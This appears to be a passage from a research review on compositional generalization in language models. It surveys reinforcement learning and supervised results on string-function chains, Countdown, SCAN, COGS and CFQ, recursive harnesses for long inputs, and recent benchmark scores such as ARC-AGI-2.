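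The skill also carried over to Countdown, a task in which the model has to reach a target such as 99 by combining given numbers, such as 95, 14 and 18, with arithmetic operations. A model that had learned basic Countdown problems solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on string functions, including pairs of them, it solved 35%, although it had no reinforcement learning on Countdown. Training on single string functions alone raised the score only to 20%. A model with the string training but no basic Countdown training failed completely. With four numbers, even the best model solved only about 6%.

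Some researchers have argued that reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing new and only makes it more likely to give answers it would have found anyway after enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues tested this by allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On chains of one or two functions, the untrained model caught up, as the sceptics would expect. On chains of five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. This is good evidence of a new ability in that setting, although a model with unlimited attempts would eventually find any answer.

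The supervised comparison is weaker than it looks because the supervised model trained on its own correct solutions, and at the start it solved few pairs. Supervised training on better examples can produce better results. When Kong and colleagues trained a model on solutions with two or three functions, it solved 30% of new pairs and 22% of new triples. Reinforcement learning then raised these rates to 67% and 55%.

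### Practising the parts or the combinations

Reinforcement learning on separate skills has mostly not been enough to teach models to combine them, even when the models have mastered each skill. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but performance on problems that needed two of them together showed little reliable improvement.

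He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, made the comparison directly, with operations on lists and other data structures. A single-step problem might ask for the result of inserting 4 at position 2 in [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. A composed problem continues from there:

$$[1,2,3] \to [1,2,4,3] \to [2,4,3] \to [2,5,4,3],$$

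where the later steps delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1. Models that practised composed problems also did well on single steps, but models that practised single steps improved little or not at all on composed problems. The gap was widest when a problem split into branches whose results had to be merged. There, accuracy after single-step practice quickly fell to near zero as problems grew, even though nearly every single step was correct in isolation. He and colleagues suggest two reasons. Errors accumulate, and the intermediate states in a long problem can differ from the starting states that the model practised on.

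Kong and colleagues tested whether training could restore a missing skill. They left eight of their 24 string functions, and every combination containing them, out of reinforcement learning, which lowered accuracy on problems with those functions. Adding combinations that contained the eight functions largely restored performance on deeper chains, but adding the functions only as single-function problems did not. The same happened when the missing skill was a way of passing results between steps, such as sending the outputs of both the first and second steps to the third. Their local-witness theorem had suggested these results.

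Models may need training on some composed examples before reinforcement learning can help. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of three to five arithmetic sub-problems, passing each result to the next. Reinforcement learning on these chains helped substantially if earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without those, it did not help, even though the model could solve the separate sub-problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast on chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3%, while supervised practice on combinations reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%.

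*Select and Improve* notes a tension with Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to compose without supervised examples of composition. The difficulty of the practice problems may explain it. Yuan's model practised on pairs, which it could already solve in some attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

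This is 81% when $p$ is 0.1 but 1.6% when $p$ is 0.001. A model that starts on chains of three to five may almost never receive a reward. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the starting difficulty.

Training on combined problems also helps with less artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and tested models on chains of three. Reinforcement learning on these pairs, rather than on the original problems, raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

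Some combinations don't need this kind of practice. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write simulations of moving objects. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from almost zero to between 60% and 70% on problems that combined features in new ways, such as a box that both rotates and moves. According to the paper, the results differ from those in *OMEGA* because two pieces of code can often be merged, while two mathematical skills may need a new idea to connect them. The model's success rate stayed near 0% on problems that required a qualitatively new kind of motion.

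Many of these tests use longer chains, so they mix recombination with length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separated the two on Countdown by drawing each solution as a tree. The expression (a + b) × (c − d) has a balanced tree, while a − (b × (c + d)) has one that leans to the right. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems whose tree shapes were absent from training, which is evidence of recombination and not just of longer output. It learned balanced trees first and remained unreliable on right-leaning trees of the same depth, possibly because a model writing from left to right must write "a −" before working out the rest.

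### Reinforcement learning on the older benchmarks

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on SCAN, COGS and CFQ, using pretrained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning used either a reward for a correct answer or one that gave partial credit for the right parts and the right structure. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

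| Test | Supervised | Simple reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 23.4% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 70.7% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 81.1% | 83.1% | 83.9% |

The gains were modest, and most disappeared when the models had ten attempts per problem. With ten attempts, the supervised model solved 23.8% of SCAN's length split, the same as the model trained with the simple reward. Reinforcement learning had mainly ranked correct answers higher among those the model could already produce. This differs from Yuan's result on long chains, but the supervised model here had already trained on many composed commands, so there was probably less left to learn.

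Reinforcement learning also changed the kind of errors the models made. Fu and Liu counted how often three-symbol fragments of the wrong answers occurred in the training data, leaving out fragments that belonged in the correct answer. On CFQ and GeoQuery, the supervised models' errors contained more fragments that were common in the training data than those of the models trained by reinforcement learning. The supervised models had evidently fallen back on familiar output more often.

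Pretraining seems to have mattered far more than the reward. Transformers trained from scratch had scored about 20% on the hard CFQ splits, while supervised training alone reached 81% here. Leakage could explain part of that difference but not the failures, since models that had probably read a great deal about SCAN still got fewer than a quarter of the longer commands right. Most COGS cases are lexical, so a score of 84% does not rule out total failure on new structures.

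### Dividing long tasks with code

A harness is the program around a language model that controls what goes into each prompt and what happens to each answer. Most harnesses for AI agents keep adding to one prompt as the agent works. After many steps, the prompt contains a long history unlike anything the model was trained on, and the model's performance tends to get worse.

Zhang and colleagues studied a different kind, the Recursive Language Model. It stores the input outside the prompt, where a main model can inspect it by writing code. The code can cut the input into pieces, send each piece to a fresh call of a language model, and combine the results. Suppose the task is to count how many questions in a long list ask about a place. If $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are short sections of the list, the system computes

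$$g(h(x_1), h(x_2), \dots, h(x_m)),$$

where $h$ is a model call that counts such questions in one section and $g$ is ordinary code that adds up the counts. A list eight times as long has eight times as many sections, but each one looks the same as before. The code for $g$ works for any number of them.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. For the largest increase in length, it trained on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and was tested on finding passages in texts of 2 to 4 million. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short training tasks, but its gains carried over poorly to the long ones. With the Recursive Language Model harness, performance on the long tasks rose closely in step with performance on the short ones.

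In a comparison of harnesses with different abilities, letting the model write code was enough when a program alone could solve the task, such as finding paths through a graph. When the task required judging many pieces of text, the code also had to be able to call the model. A typical coding agent that could delegate work did worse on these tasks, partly because it had learned habits that are manageable only for short inputs, like writing out long intermediate lists by hand.

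This is compositional generalization by the whole system. The harness keeps unfamiliar inputs away from the network, which has not become better at handling them. Zhang and colleagues describe each call as "locally in-distribution", by which they loosely mean that the model can reasonably be expected to handle the prompt. Long multiplication on paper works in much the same way for people. Someone who could never multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally can do it on paper by looking at two digits at a time.

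The main model itself then has to find the right way to divide the problem, which is the difficult part. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this skill transferred to eight harder benchmarks that did not directly share a structure with the training tasks. The table gives average scores for two models.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive Language Model, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
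| After training on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| After training on tailored artificial tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |

The harness greatly improved the stronger model's performance but initially lowered the weaker one's. Training on short tasks did little more than make up for the weaker model's loss, and it raised the stronger model's score by just 2.4 points. The models evidently learned less about dividing other problems than about dividing the ones they trained on.

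Claude Opus 5.5 created the tailored tasks by studying separate examples from each benchmark, proposing a way to divide the work, and building artificial problems that could be divided the same way. Supervised training on worked solutions to these problems helped more, raising the stronger model's average further, to 58.5. This shows that people or another model can teach a network how to divide a known type of problem, but not that the network would find the division for an unknown type.

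In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much performance drops when tasks are combined in one long prompt. They picked 87 problems that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time and strung them together in random sets of four, with each answer unlocking the next problem. If earlier problems had no effect on later ones, the model should have completed about 90% of the sets, but it completed only 55%. Telling it to start a fresh copy of the system for each remaining problem lowered this to 47%, while training it to do so raised it to 77.5%. Much of the loss therefore came from keeping the earlier work in the prompt.

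### What the scores of current models show

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Many puzzles combine several rules, such as one that moves shapes and another that makes the movement depend on colour. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

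A system that could only look up stored answers would not get such a score on puzzles it had never seen. The result is strong evidence that a leading model can infer several simple rules from a few examples and use them together, and it rules out any general claim that neural networks cannot do this. It is unclear how far the puzzles were from the training data, because OpenAI has not published that data and a developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. As with Lake and Baroni's invented languages, each puzzle could be new while the kind of puzzle was thoroughly familiar. There is also no matching score on familiar combinations of the same rules, so the result does not measure the gap between familiar and new combinations, as SCAN and CFQ do.

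*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

The drop could come from pattern matching, since the close variants resemble the changed names and numbers of GSM-Symbolic, or from random errors. A model that slipped at random on 3% of its answers would get five in a row right only 86% of the time, even if every variant were equally easy for it. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing errors on the variants with errors on exact repetitions. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Some of these errors might be failures of attribute binding and others failures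 to make out an object at all, but the total does not separate them. The exam does show that a model can score near 100% on one try and still answer a substantial number of questions unreliably.

One way around unknown training data is to hold nothing out and look at the rule a model finds. Xu and colleagues used inputs of four letters, each with two possible values. Every letter controlled four cells of a 4 × 4 grid. They showed the models all 16 possible inputs with their grids and asked for a program that would produce them. A program that treats the letters separately needs a table with 40 entries, and one that simply lists all the examples needs 320. The score was

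$$100\times\frac{320-L}{320-40},$$

where $L$ is the size of the program's table plus 20 for every grid it got wrong, with scores limited to the range from 0 to 100.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 when each letter controlled one row, but less than 1 when each controlled four scattered cells, because its programs listed nearly all the examples. The best of the 11 models scored 10 on the scattered cells. Both tasks have the same compositional structure, so these models depended on a convenient layout to find it. But a list of examples is still a correct program, and a model that writes one may still be able to find the rule. Asking for answers directly also gave quite different results. When each letter controlled a square block, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the right grid for 87% of new inputs after seeing eight examples, while its programs scored only 2. Most of the models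 date from 2024 and early 2025, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-2.
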